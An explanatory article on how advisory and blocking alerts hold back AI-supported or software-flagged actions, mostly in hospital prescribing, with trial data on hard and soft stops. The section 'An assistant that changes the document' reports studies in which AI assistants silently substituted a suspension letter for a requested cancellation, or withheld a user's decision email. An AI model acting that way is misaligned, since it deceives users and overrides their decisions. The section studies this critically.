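# Mandatory and blocking cues that hold back AI-supported actions

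## What it means to hold back an AI-supported action

An AI-supported action is one that a person takes on an AI's recommendation, or that an AI takes on a person's behalf. Examples include a doctor ordering the dose that a program suggested and a software agent sending an email for its owner. Many interfaces show only advisory cues, which are messages the user may ignore while the action goes ahead. Others use blocking cues, which keep the action from running until the user acknowledges the message, does what it requires or overrides it. A mandatory cue is one that the user must answer at some point, and it blocks only if the action waits for the answer. For example, a form that allows a drug to be dispensed but requires a reason by the end of the shift is mandatory but not blocking.

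### An old kidney test

A hospital program recommends a dose of an oral anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends on how well the kidneys work, because they clear part of the drug from the body. If they have weakened, the drug builds up and the patient may bleed. The program estimates kidney function from the patient's last blood test, which is six months old.

Whether that is too old depends on the patient. *Non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants in patients with an increased risk*, a set of recommendations for this class of drug, gives a rule of thumb in which the longest permissible gap between tests, in months, is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR, the volume the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute) divided by ten. A patient with a GFR of 80 can go eight months, so the test is still valid. A patient with a GFR of 40 needed a new one after four.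 *Patient Education on Oral Anticoagulation* reports that the European Heart Rhythm Association instead recommends a test at least once a year for everybody, and every six months for patients who are frail, over 75, or have a creatinine clearance (a related measure of kidney function) between 30 and 60. On that schedule, a patient with a clearance of 40 is only now due. Somebody in the hospital has to choose a schedule before any software can identify a test as out of date.

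Software can step in at several points between the recommendation and the first tablet. The earliest comes before the doctor has seen anything, when the program can simply show no dose until a fresh result arrives. The ordering software can also change the choices on offer without any message at all. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, according to *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the medical record system calculated creatinine clearance in real time and, for patients below 50, altered the list of doses, the default dose and the default frequency. (With a six-month-old test behind it, such a default could be wrong and look perfectly ordinary.)

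The program can advise the doctor by showing the test date beside the dose on the screen. When the doctor signs, the software can hold the order. The order then goes to a pharmacist, who can hold it again, and then to a nurse with a scanner at the bedside. A later stop undoes more work, since the doctor has already explained the treatment and moved on to another patient, but it can also be based on a newer test result if one has come in.

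### The parts of a blocking cue

Suppose the hospital decides to hold the order at the signature. The hold has seven parts, each with a counterpart in a prescription check used in Shanghai. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this check at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that handled about 2.56 million prescriptions in 2024. The check uses fixed rules and no AI. It sorts its alerts into reminders, warnings and a mandatory level, and the warnings are the best comparison for the hold.

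| Part | Kidney example | Shanghai warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The last test is older than this patient's interval allows | The prescription breaks a rule based on package inserts, guidelines, expert consensus or past prescriptions |
| Held action | Sending the order to the pharmacy | Forwarding the prescription to pricing and dispensing |
| Information shown | The recommended dose, the old result and its date | An alert, with which the physician agrees or disagrees |
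| Release condition | A new result, and a dose that fits it | A revised prescription |
| Override | A written reason why the patient cannot wait | A written reason, which a pharmacist reviews if one is online |
| When nobody answers | The order stays a draft, and a pharmacist gets a call | If the pharmacist is silent for 30 seconds, the prescription goes out |
| Record | Who saw the cue, what they did, when and why | An automatic log of the review |

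The trigger can be a rule or the output of a model. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 randomised trials, distinguishes rule-based systems, which turn guidelines into fixed alerts usually set off by a threshold, from AI-based ones, which use data gathered over time to predict an individual patient's risk or recommend a treatment. Anyone can check the rule "older than four months". A model might catch a patient whose test is recent but whose kidneys have since begun to fail, though a doctor would find it harder to see why the order had stopped. Two physicians interviewed for *Hospital physicians' reasoning and information needs in the diagnosis and prevention* of drug-induced kidney injury remarked that dosing alerts use the absolute creatinine value when the trend might matter more.

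The release condition needs as much care as the trigger. If ordering a new test is enough to release the drug, the patient may take it before the result exists. If any measure of kidney function is enough, the drug may be released on the basis of the wrong one. *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing* explains that doses of these anticoagulants should be based on creatinine clearance, because the more common estimated GFR can overstate kidney function and so lead to bleeding. The same study analysed the records of 20.5 million adults in England and found that fewer patients had a creatinine clearance value on file than an estimated GFR.

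Designers can easily overlook what happens when nobody answers. In Shanghai, the prescription is released if the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds. Tang and colleagues count 1,384 prescriptions that reached a pharmacist, of which 295 ran past the 30 seconds, and 221 of those were issued. When a kidney test is out of date, holding the order until someone answers looks safer, but a missed anticoagulant dose has its own risk. The protection fades within 12 to 24 hours of the last dose, according to *Patient Education on Oral Anticoagulation*, so an order that stays a draft over a weekend could leave the patient open to a clot. The telephone call in the table is there to pass the question to someone who is available.

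### Holding the action or withholding the advice

If the software holds the order, the doctor has already seen the recommended dose and may keep to it when the new test comes back. If it withholds the recommendation instead, the doctor sees no figure but can still work out a dose alone and order it. Withholding the recommendation therefore removes only the AI's contribution until some condition is met. A hospital that wants to prevent any dose based on old data has to hold the order as well.

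So far the AI has only advised. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies, divides exchanges between people and AI into small moves that help show where advice ends. Predicting means producing a solution to the task, which either party can do. Deciding means weighing that solution with everything else known about the case and settling the outcome, which the user typically did in the studies. Delegating means choosing whether to keep the task or hand it to the other party. The kidney program predicts and the doctor decides. If the program is replaced with an agent that renews prescriptions by itself, the doctor has delegated. There may then be no on-screen recommendation to withhold, and only the execution can be held back, as when an approval prompt pauses an agent until a person allows or denies the next step.

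Asking whether a human or a machine carries out the action is a poor way to tell the two arrangements apart. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a warehouse in which an AI component decides that an item needs reordering. Another AI, ordinary software or a clerk may then place the order, and in each case Herrmann wants a person to be able to review it and change its timing or quantity before it proceeds. Herrmann also mentions AI decisions that human staff carry out without question. These staff decide nothing, so for the purpose of a blocking cue the AI is acting.

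### Forcing functions, levels of automation and tiers

Engineers were holding back actions long before AI recommended them. The best-known description of the idea is in the psychologist Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), first published in 1988. Norman defines a forcing function as a constraint that prevents the next step when the current one has failed. An interlock forces operations to happen in the proper order, as when a microwave oven cuts its power the instant the door opens. A lock-in keeps an operation going, as when a program will not close until the user has dealt with unsaved work. A lockout keeps people away from a danger or prevents an event, and Norman's example is a ground-floor stairwell gate that keeps people fleeing a fire from running down into the basement. Requiring a fresh kidney result before the signature is an interlock, and removing the full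 dose from the menu for every patient with weak kidneys would be a lockout.

Norman knew that people don't always put up with such restrictions. Trains and many power tools have a dead man's switch, which the operator must hold down for the machine to run, and some operators tied it down or put a weight on the pedal. Manufacturers responded with switches that require medium pressure, repeated presses or replies to questions. A weight on a pedal meets the release condition without an alert driver, much as a single typed letter can satisfy a box that asks for a clinical reason.

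A forcing function constrains the human's next step. The complementary question of how far the machine should go by itself goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their scale of levels of automation runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, describes the middle levels. At level 4 the computer recommends one way to do the task. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts automatically unless the human vetoes within a limited time.

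Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, with the same proposed order and the same two buttons. If the doctor is called away before responding, the order waits under level 5 (consent), but under level 6 (veto) the patient gets the drug. A timed veto therefore delays an action without blocking it in the strict sense. The Shanghai check combines both. The physician must respond to a warning before the process can continue, while the pharmacist who reviews the physician's reason has a 30-second veto. Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not establish whether consent or veto is better for a given task. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan's later remark that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

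Hospitals began to sort warnings into tiers by severity because order-entry software, which checks each prescription against lists of interactions and limits, produces more warnings than anyone can treat as equally urgent. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes tiering as one of the most important ways to reduce overriding, but reports no agreement in the literature on how many tiers there should be or what to call them. A warning's tier also doesn't by itself determine how strongly it holds the doctor back. The kidney-transplant system in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* had red alerts for life-threatening interactions, orange for potentially serious ones and yellow for required monitoring, which would include an overdue kidney test. Some of its alerts interrupted the doctor with a pop-up, but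 the doctor could carry on without responding. At the Shanghai hospital, the top tier does block prescriptions, but only 3,427 of 123,914 flagged prescriptions, just under 3%, fell into it.

One early comparison suggests that sorting alerts by severity makes a considerable difference to whether clinicians accept them. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises the work of Paterno and colleagues, who examined alert data from 2004 at two hospitals. Clinicians accepted the most severe warnings 100% of the time where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% of the time where it did not. The 100% rate may not show that clinicians agreed with the warnings, because a lock with no override would produce the same rate whatever they thought. Hospital staff call such a lock a hard stop, and an interruption that the user can dismiss alone a soft stop.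 Usage varies, however, and Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, call a stop hard even if it opens after a call to a pharmacist.

### How often a cue is right, and what people do with it

A block delays an action whether or not anything is wrong, so it matters a lot how often its trigger is right. The usual measure is positive predictive value, the share of triggered cues that point to a real problem. Suppose the rule about old kidney tests fires 100 times, the hospital retests all 100 patients, and 12 have lost enough kidney function to need a different dose. The positive predictive value is 12%, and in the other 88 cases the doctor waited for a result that changed nothing. The figure depends on what counts as a real problem. If the problem is an overdue test rather than a wrong dose, all 100 cues were correct and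 the value is 100%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. If 50 of 1,000 orders at a clinic have the wrong dose, a trigger that catches 80% of the wrong orders and fires on 10% of the correct ones raises 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 30%. At a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 orders are wrong, the same trigger raises 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the value falls to about 7%. Positive predictive value also doesn't count missed errors, such as the 10 wrong doses that went through without an alert at the first clinic.

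Hospitals rarely know how many of their alerts are false, and they tend to report how often prescribers override them instead. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug-interaction alerts that the system classed as very severe. An override does not prove the alert false, because the prescriber may be wrong. But pharmacists who reviewed overrides saw reason to recommend something in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that most of the overrides were sound. The software raised false alerts partly because its screening interval was too broad, and a single combination of anticoagulants accounted for half of all the alerts.

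Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows when people see too many cues, most of them irrelevant. In the kidney-injury interviews, 7 of 13 doctors complained of alert overload or warned that future systems would cause it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, so that a person accepts a wrong recommendation or misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. It is close to what Herrmann calls over-trust, meaning trust that exceeds the AI's actual reliability. In the kidney case, both lead to the same mistake, even though alert fatigue involves too little regard for the machine and automation bias too much. A tired doctor dismisses the warning about the old test because such warnings are usually unimportant, and signs for the recommended dose because the program is usually right.

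## Degrees of force, from advice to an absolute block

A doctor who signs out of habit can miss a date in small print, but a locked order makes the doctor do something, even if only ring a pharmacist. The table applies seven degrees of force to the anticoagulant order with the six-month-old kidney test. The third column gives the least the doctor must do before the order goes through, because a hurried doctor will often do no more.

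| Degree | In the kidney example | What the doctor must do | What the system can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | The test date appears beside the dose | Nothing | The date was on the screen |
| Interrupting advice | A message about the old test slides across the order, but the sign button still works | Nothing | The message appeared, and when |
| Required acknowledgement | The sign button does not work until the doctor presses "OK" | Press a button | Somebody using the doctor's account pressed it |
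| Required reason | The doctor has to pick or type a reason for going ahead | Supply a reason, good or bad | The doctor gave that reason |
| Required act | The order waits until the doctor orders a new test or enters a newer result | Order the test or enter the result | The record now contains a test order or a newer value |
| Release by another person | The order waits for a pharmacist | Get the pharmacist to release it | A second account approved the order |
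| No override | The order waits for a new laboratory result, and nobody can waive it | Wait, or give up the order | This software sent no order without a new result |

The first two degrees are advisory cues and the other five are blocking cues. They are ranked by what is required to release the action, which only roughly predicts how long release takes. A pharmacist at the next desk may release an order in ten seconds, while a required blood test may take until the afternoon.

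### Advice that leaves the action free

Doctors have to go looking for a passively displayed message but not for interrupting advice, and this difference seems to matter a good deal. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found health care providers much more responsive to interruptive alerts than to non-interruptive ones. Providers could postpone the interruptive alert, but it came back, and postponing it took no less time than completing it. Such an alert is still advice if the provider can keep working after each postponement, though it becomes more of a nuisance each time it returns.

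In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension for ChatGPT and Claude that they call "a peripheral aid rather than a gatekeeper". After each answer, a second language model, by default from a different company, checks the exchange for fourteen kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and facts the chatbot may have invented. A small label under the answer turns green, yellow or red, and the user can click it for an explanation. The extension never holds back a prompt or changes an answer, and the user doesn't have to read the warnings.

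Forty-five people used the extension for two weeks, with the warnings hidden in the first week and visible in the second. Nearly all of them reported greater awareness of possible AI harms, but the researchers found that awareness alone did not necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behaviour. Everyone had the week without visible warnings first, so some of the rise in awareness may have come from taking part in a study about AI risks.

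Participants found the coloured labels minimally disruptive, but they would probably not tolerate the same tool as a block. In the second week it flagged 1,537 of 3,503 answers, which would have meant about five compulsory stops a day for each participant. People also often disagree about the judgements behind these flags. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, a second human annotator agreed with them 71% of the time about whether there was any problem, and the auditing model agreed 75% of the time. The model's figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose its instructions from ten versions based on which did best on those same conversations.

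Advice also varies in what it tells the user to do. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues distinguish attention signals, which mark a decision as important, from action signals, which recommend a particular choice. "This kidney test is six months old" is an attention signal, and "order a new creatinine test" is an action signal. Neither type has any force of its own, since a hospital could print either signal beside the dose or block the order until the user responds to it.

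The team tested both kinds of signal on about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, from 55 countries. At critical moments, the AI revealed the best move in some games (an action signal), said only that the moment was critical in others (an attention signal), and gave no help in the rest. Both kinds of signal improved play compared with no help. Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals helped less at the critical moment but led to stronger play afterwards. For expert players they provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less from them.

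This is a reason to be careful with ready-made answers, but chess is only loosely comparable to medicine. A chess player's next move continues a plan that the AI has just interrupted, whereas a doctor's next patient is usually a separate problem.

### What an answer proves

When an order is held until someone responds to an alert, the hospital accumulates records of those responses. A click on "OK" shows only that somebody clicked, not that the doctor read the message or agreed with it. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which examined overrides in a Korean emergency department, suggests that measuring whether physicians paid attention would take a device such as an eye tracker.

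In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription, not if they just acknowledged the alert. Some earlier researchers had also counted cases where doctors overrode an alert and gave "intention to monitor" as their reason. Hussain and colleagues cite a study by Slight and colleagues that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases. In the kidney example, entering "will recheck creatinine tomorrow" would release the order today, even if nobody then did the test.

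Counting clicks can also understate how often doctors accept advice. A doctor may dismiss a warning and lower the dose an hour later, or a pharmacist may ring and talk the doctor into a change. Three of the articles in the review measured acceptance both by counting clicks in the alert window and by searching the patient's chart for a change. The acceptance rates were 26%, 40% and 18% by clicks, and 41%, 66% and 47% by charts. So a click on "override" or "OK" is weak evidence of whether the doctor accepted the advice.

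A required act is better evidence because it leaves a record outside the alert window. The software can check whether a test was ordered and, later, whether a result came back. It can check much less if the doctor types in the new value, which may come from another hospital's report or from memory.

Requiring a pharmacist to release the order involves a second person, but the record is just another click, showing who approved the order and when. It does not show whether the pharmacist looked at the kidney result, just as the doctor's click does not show whether the doctor did. If the doctor only has to tick "I have spoken to a pharmacist", the pharmacist does not release the order, and the cue is a required reason with one permitted answer.

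If the block has no override, the hospital can be sure that this software sent orders only when there was a new result. A patient without a new result may still have received the drug, because somebody could have written the order on paper.

### Where a hard stop begins

Researchers draw the line between the hospital terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" in different places. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reserve "hard stop" for an alert that prevents the action or lets it proceed only if a third party overrides it. In the kidney example, only an alert that requires a pharmacist's release or allows no override would be a hard stop.

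Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, use "hard stop" much more broadly than Powers and colleagues do. Blackburn and colleagues interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a state law that limits a first opioid prescription to five days for acute pain and seven after surgery. In their classification, a prescriber can close a soft stop without making any decision but must respond to a hard stop before continuing. One prescriber described having to click yes or no to indicate whether the prescription complied with the law. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as a hard stop, but Powers and colleagues would not, because the prescriber can clear it alone in a second. Blackburn and colleagues use the same term for an absolute block, which another prescriber described as software that accepted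 no order outside the legal limits.

The administrators weren't consistent either. One said that alerts in the record meant doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that", and then described an alert that appears when a doctor wants to prescribe more. Blackburn and colleagues report that administrators often called it an alert or reminder when the software seemed to be stopping the prescription.

Other reviews define hard stops differently. Feldman and colleagues include stops that the user can get past after "significant required action", which would include some required acts. Hussain and colleagues describe hard stops as imposing heavy time penalties to override, so their criterion is how long the override takes. Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020), in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, found two kinds of hard stop among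 the 27 studies they reviewed and classified them separately. They group stops that need only a click with ordinary alerts and reminders. They put stops that prevent the order, for example by directing the physician to call the laboratory director, in a new category called "restriction of choice", along with systems from which the hospital has removed the test entirely.

Even a careful label can get lost in a summary. One trial's title calls its alert "nearly hard stop", but AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, calls it "the hard stop" in its summary.

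Results are hard to compare when the same term covers different degrees of force. Suppose two hospitals each report on a "hard stop" that holds an order when the patient's kidney test is out of date. At the first, the clinician can release the order with a click, and 90 of 100 orders go ahead without a new test. At the second, a pharmacist must release it, and 20 of 100 do. The average, 55, describes neither hospital. A manager who reads the second hospital's report but installs the first one's software will see a smaller effect than the report led them to expect.

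The definition also affects which studies get into a review. Hussain and colleagues excluded hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers act when they are free to choose. A reviewer who did the same but relied only on labels would exclude the North Carolina yes-or-no message, even though it leaves the prescriber almost entirely free. Powers and colleagues may instead have included stops that were weaker than their own definition. According to TechTarget, some hard stops in the studies they reviewed were fields that users had to fill in before continuing, which would not meet the definition if the ordering doctor could fill them in alone. Studies would be much easier to use if they stated what releases the action and who can release it.

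### Mandatory without blocking

Suppose the doctor orders the anticoagulant based on the old test and must explain the order on a form by the end of the shift. The form is mandatory but doesn't block the order, so it can't protect this patient from a wrong first dose. It can prompt the doctor to order a new test before the second dose, and the hospital can learn from these forms how often orders based on old results go through and why. The doctor might also give more thoughtful answers than when unlocking a blocked order, because there is no need to say whatever will release the drug. But the doctor is explaining a decision already made, and may remember it as more careful than it was.

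The hospital might enforce the form by preventing the doctor from closing the patient's chart until the form is complete. This cue would block closing the chart, but not prescribing. Whether a cue is blocking therefore depends on the action in question, and a study that reports a "hard stop" on chart closure has not tested a hard stop on prescribing.

Blocking cues are also easier to avoid in one respect. A doctor can delete a held order to avoid answering the question attached to it, but can't avoid a form due at the end of the shift by deleting anything.

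### Countdowns, single keys and ticked boxes

Some designs look stronger or weaker than they are. A countdown that sends the order after 60 seconds unless the doctor objects is a delay, like the pharmacist's 30-second veto in Shanghai. If the doctor doesn't respond, they may have agreed or may have left the room. A countdown that cancels the order unless the doctor confirms it is a required acknowledgement with a deadline.

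A window that the doctor can close with one key is a blocking cue if the order waits for that key. It is a very weak one, especially when the key is Enter and the doctor is already typing, because the doctor may close the window before seeing it. The time between the window's appearance and the keystroke is worth recording. Nobody can read a warning in a fifth of a second, though a longer gap doesn't prove that the doctor read it.

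A confirmation box that is already ticked when the page opens is a passive display, because the doctor can sign exactly as before. If the box is labelled "I have checked this patient's kidney function", it is worse than an ordinary passive display, since the record now contains a statement that the doctor never made. The same sentence would be a required acknowledgement if the box started empty and the doctor had to tick it.

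Defaults cause a similar confusion. A doctor who mistakes a default for a rule can end up following it as one, despite being free to change it. In the North Carolina study, one prescriber's software filled in three days for an opioid prescription, and the prescriber had come to believe that three days was the legal limit for acute pain, when the limit was five.

### An assistant that changes the document

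An AI assistant that disagrees with an instruction can object before carrying it out, or appear to comply while producing something else. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 360 people in the United States. Each participant played an investor with $10,000 in a startup and used an AI assistant to write a letter encouraging others to invest. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

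Yang scripted the assistant's replies differently for each of six groups. In the four groups where the assistant objected or asked permission to give its view, a participant who repeated the instruction got the cancellation letter at once. In the last group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without telling the participant.

| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
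|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Openly resisted, citing the shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Silently wrote a suspension letter | 86.7% | 11.7% |

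Open resistance here was a weak block, close to a required acknowledgement, since asking again released the letter. Yang calls two of the versions "soft" and "hard" resistance, but a second request released the letter in both. Even so, the share of people who sent a letter fell by between 28 and 42 percentage points, a large effect for such a small obstacle. This doesn't show that the objections prevented mistakes, because nothing in the story made cancelling a mistake. Even when the assistant complied, 43% of participants said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment, so some of those who sent nothing may have been glad of the pause. Others may not have bothered to ask twice.

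When the assistant silently substituted the suspension letter, 45 of 60 participants sent it, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The whole letter had been on their screens. They rated how much the assistant questioned their decision at 2.57 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 2.52 from people whose assistant had complied. Participants could ask for changes, but asking about tone only produced a tidier suspension letter, and they had to ask about the substance to get it corrected. Yang asked about intentions after the letter had been sent, so the other 34 may have noticed the change and agreed with it, or may have accepted it later.

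The experiment used only one fictional investment. Yang also excluded 125 of 485 completed sessions after a technical incident during which people finished suspiciously fast. Including those sessions hardly changes the result; 11.2% of the substitution group then sent a real cancellation.

Commercial models sometimes make this kind of substitution without being scripted to. Yang had six of them help a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 replies, 9 carried out the decision, 45 withheld the email and 36 contained an email that announced a pause or delay instead. All 90 came from the same scenario, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

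Silent substitution is not one of the seven degrees, because it doesn't hold the action back or give the user a cue. Suppose the doctor orders the standard anticoagulant dose and an assistant, relying on the old kidney test, writes a lower one into the order. The lower dose may be correct, but the doctor signs for it without having chosen it, and the record shows an ordinary signature. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any material departure separately from the document and get explicit approval for it. Here, the changed order would wait until the doctor had seen both doses and approved the lower one.

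## Whether blocking changes what people do

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from alerts that follow fixed rules, most of them in hospitals. In these studies, no AI had recommended the action that the alert held back or questioned.

Some findings about these alerts should still hold when an AI makes the recommendation. A call to the pharmacy to release an order takes just as long whether a rule or a model stopped it, so a busy doctor has the same reason to give up. The percentages are less likely to hold, because they depend on how much clinicians trust the alert, and a model's reasons are harder to check than a fixed rule's. They also depend on who proposed the order. In the hospital studies below, the clinician chose the drug or test and the software flagged it. It is unclear from these studies whether a doctor who got the order from an AI would drop it more readily, having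 put less thought into it, or insist on it because an AI had already endorsed it.

### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept doing it. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a stronger intervention.

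When a clinician ordered warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic, or the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, a pop-up showed a message that the software could not process the order. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic before the order would go through. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic had to contact the inpatient pharmacy.

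Clinicians could override the alert in two ways. They could bypass the ordering software by calling a pharmacist, which meant another person released the order. Or they could enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems. This second option required a reason and accepted only one, and clinicians used it for just seven alerts. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, called the override "deliberately inconvenient".

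The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the pop-up and 986 to the usual telephone call from a pharmacist. (Published accounts of the trial give the total as either 1,971 or 1,981.) Almost all were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. They placed 8,826 orders for one drug or the other, but only about 100 clinicians ever combined the two, and the trial's main result depends on them. In the pop-up group, 55 clinicians set off 194 alerts, while 45 in the telephone group placed orders that would have set off 148.

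The researchers counted a "desired response" when the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2%) in the pop-up group and in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) in the telephone group. Clinicians reordered in 43% of cases with the pop-up and 86% without it, so the pop-up cut reordering by half. Strom and Schinnar write that the pop-up made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the difference in the odds of reordering, which were about 0.75 to 1 (83 to 111) in the pop-up group and 6.4 to 1 (128 to 20) in the telephone group.

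The ten-minute limit probably favours the pop-up, which interrupted clinicians as they placed the order, whereas a pharmacist had to notice the combination and then reach the clinician by telephone. If the pharmacist called after twenty minutes and the clinician then cancelled the order, the trial would not have counted the change. It would also have missed a clinician who abandoned the order when the pop-up appeared but placed it again later that day. The gap of 44 percentage points is a good measure of the immediate response to the alert, but a poorer measure of which drugs the patients ended up taking.

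The effect also faded. Desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. After another six months, the figure might have been well below 57%.

A desired response was not always the right decision, because some patients need both drugs. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that about 300 patients a year received the combination, sometimes with good reason, as in patients with HIV. If a clinician abandoned an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed, that would still have counted as a desired response.

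Each month the researchers looked for patients whose treatment the pop-up had delayed or interrupted, and they found four in total. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get an appropriate preventive course of it. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed. The on-screen instructions may not have helped in the warfarin cases, since they covered how to obtain the antibiotic urgently but not how to obtain warfarin for a patient who had to stay on the antibiotic.

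The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still stopped the trial after about six of its planned seven months. The board had earlier hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the pop-up would work that it questioned whether leaving half the clinicians without it was ethical. Strom and Schinnar do not claim to know whether the pop-up did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

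### An alert that only required an answer

The same group tested a weaker cue at almost the same time. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as ibuprofen. Half of the clinicians saw a commercial alert that needed no reply. The other half saw a customised alert that they had to answer, which the researchers intended to be stronger.

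| | Warfarin with the antibiotic | Warfarin with an NSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Cue under test | Nearly hard stop | Alert that required a response |
| Comparison | Telephone call from a pharmacist | Passive alert on the screen |
| Clinicians | 1,971 or 1,981 | 1,963 |
| Desired responses, cue under test | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Desired responses, comparison | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |
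| Odds ratio for the unwanted order | 0.12 (95% interval 0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.16) |
| Ran from | August 2006 to February 2007 | August 2006 to December 2007 |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer unwanted orders with the new cue. In the NSAID trial, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.16, so the required response could have done anything from cutting the odds of an unwanted order by about 30% to doubling them. That range includes a modest benefit but nothing close to the effect of the nearly hard stop.

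Together, the trials suggest that requiring clinicians to answer an alert adds little to its effect, but requiring them to phone someone adds a lot. Clinicians can click through an alert in a second without having to tell anyone else their reason. A phone call takes minutes, and they have to defend the order to a pharmacist who may know more about the drug interaction.

But the trials differed in more than the strength of the cue. The nearly hard stop was compared with a telephone call that could come after the ten minutes were up, while the NSAID alert was compared with another on-screen message. The drugs were different too. Strom called warfarin with the antibiotic "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", and clinicians who agreed with him would have had more reason to change their orders. The words "completely prohibited" may also have had an effect,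 regardless of what the override required. A cleaner trial would show everybody the same warning about the same two drugs and vary only what it takes to release the order.

A warning that people can click past works well in some settings. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people in a laboratory study simulated phishing emails, which lure people to fake websites. All but a few fell for at least one. Some participants then saw an active browser warning, which interrupted them and made them choose whether to continue, and 79% of them heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning, which didn't interrupt.

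Requiring a click made a large difference among web users, but Strom and colleagues detected none among clinicians. Perhaps interruption helps people who would otherwise miss the message. If the clinicians had already noticed the passive alert and decided to ignore it, making them answer a similar alert gave them no new reason to stop. The web users also had less to lose by turning back, because they could visit the shop's real site later, whereas a clinician who decided against a painkiller would still have a patient in pain.

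### Hard and soft stops side by side

A hospital choosing between a hard and a soft stop can learn most from studies that test both on the same problem. Powers and colleagues found only four in their 2018 review, and the hard stop did better in three of them. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which quotes the review, reports that none of the four compared adverse events. The studies can therefore show that clinicians are more likely to comply with a hard stop, but not that patients are safer with one.

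The clearest evidence for the hard stop comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors often ordered a laboratory test without realising that somebody had already ordered it that day. In *Reducing duplicate testing*, Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) compared a hard stop, which made doctors who still wanted the duplicate telephone the laboratory and justify it, with a "Smart Alert", which let them continue without giving a reason. The hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time and the Smart Alert 42.6%. The clinic saved $16.08 per hard-stop alert and $3.52 per Smart Alert.

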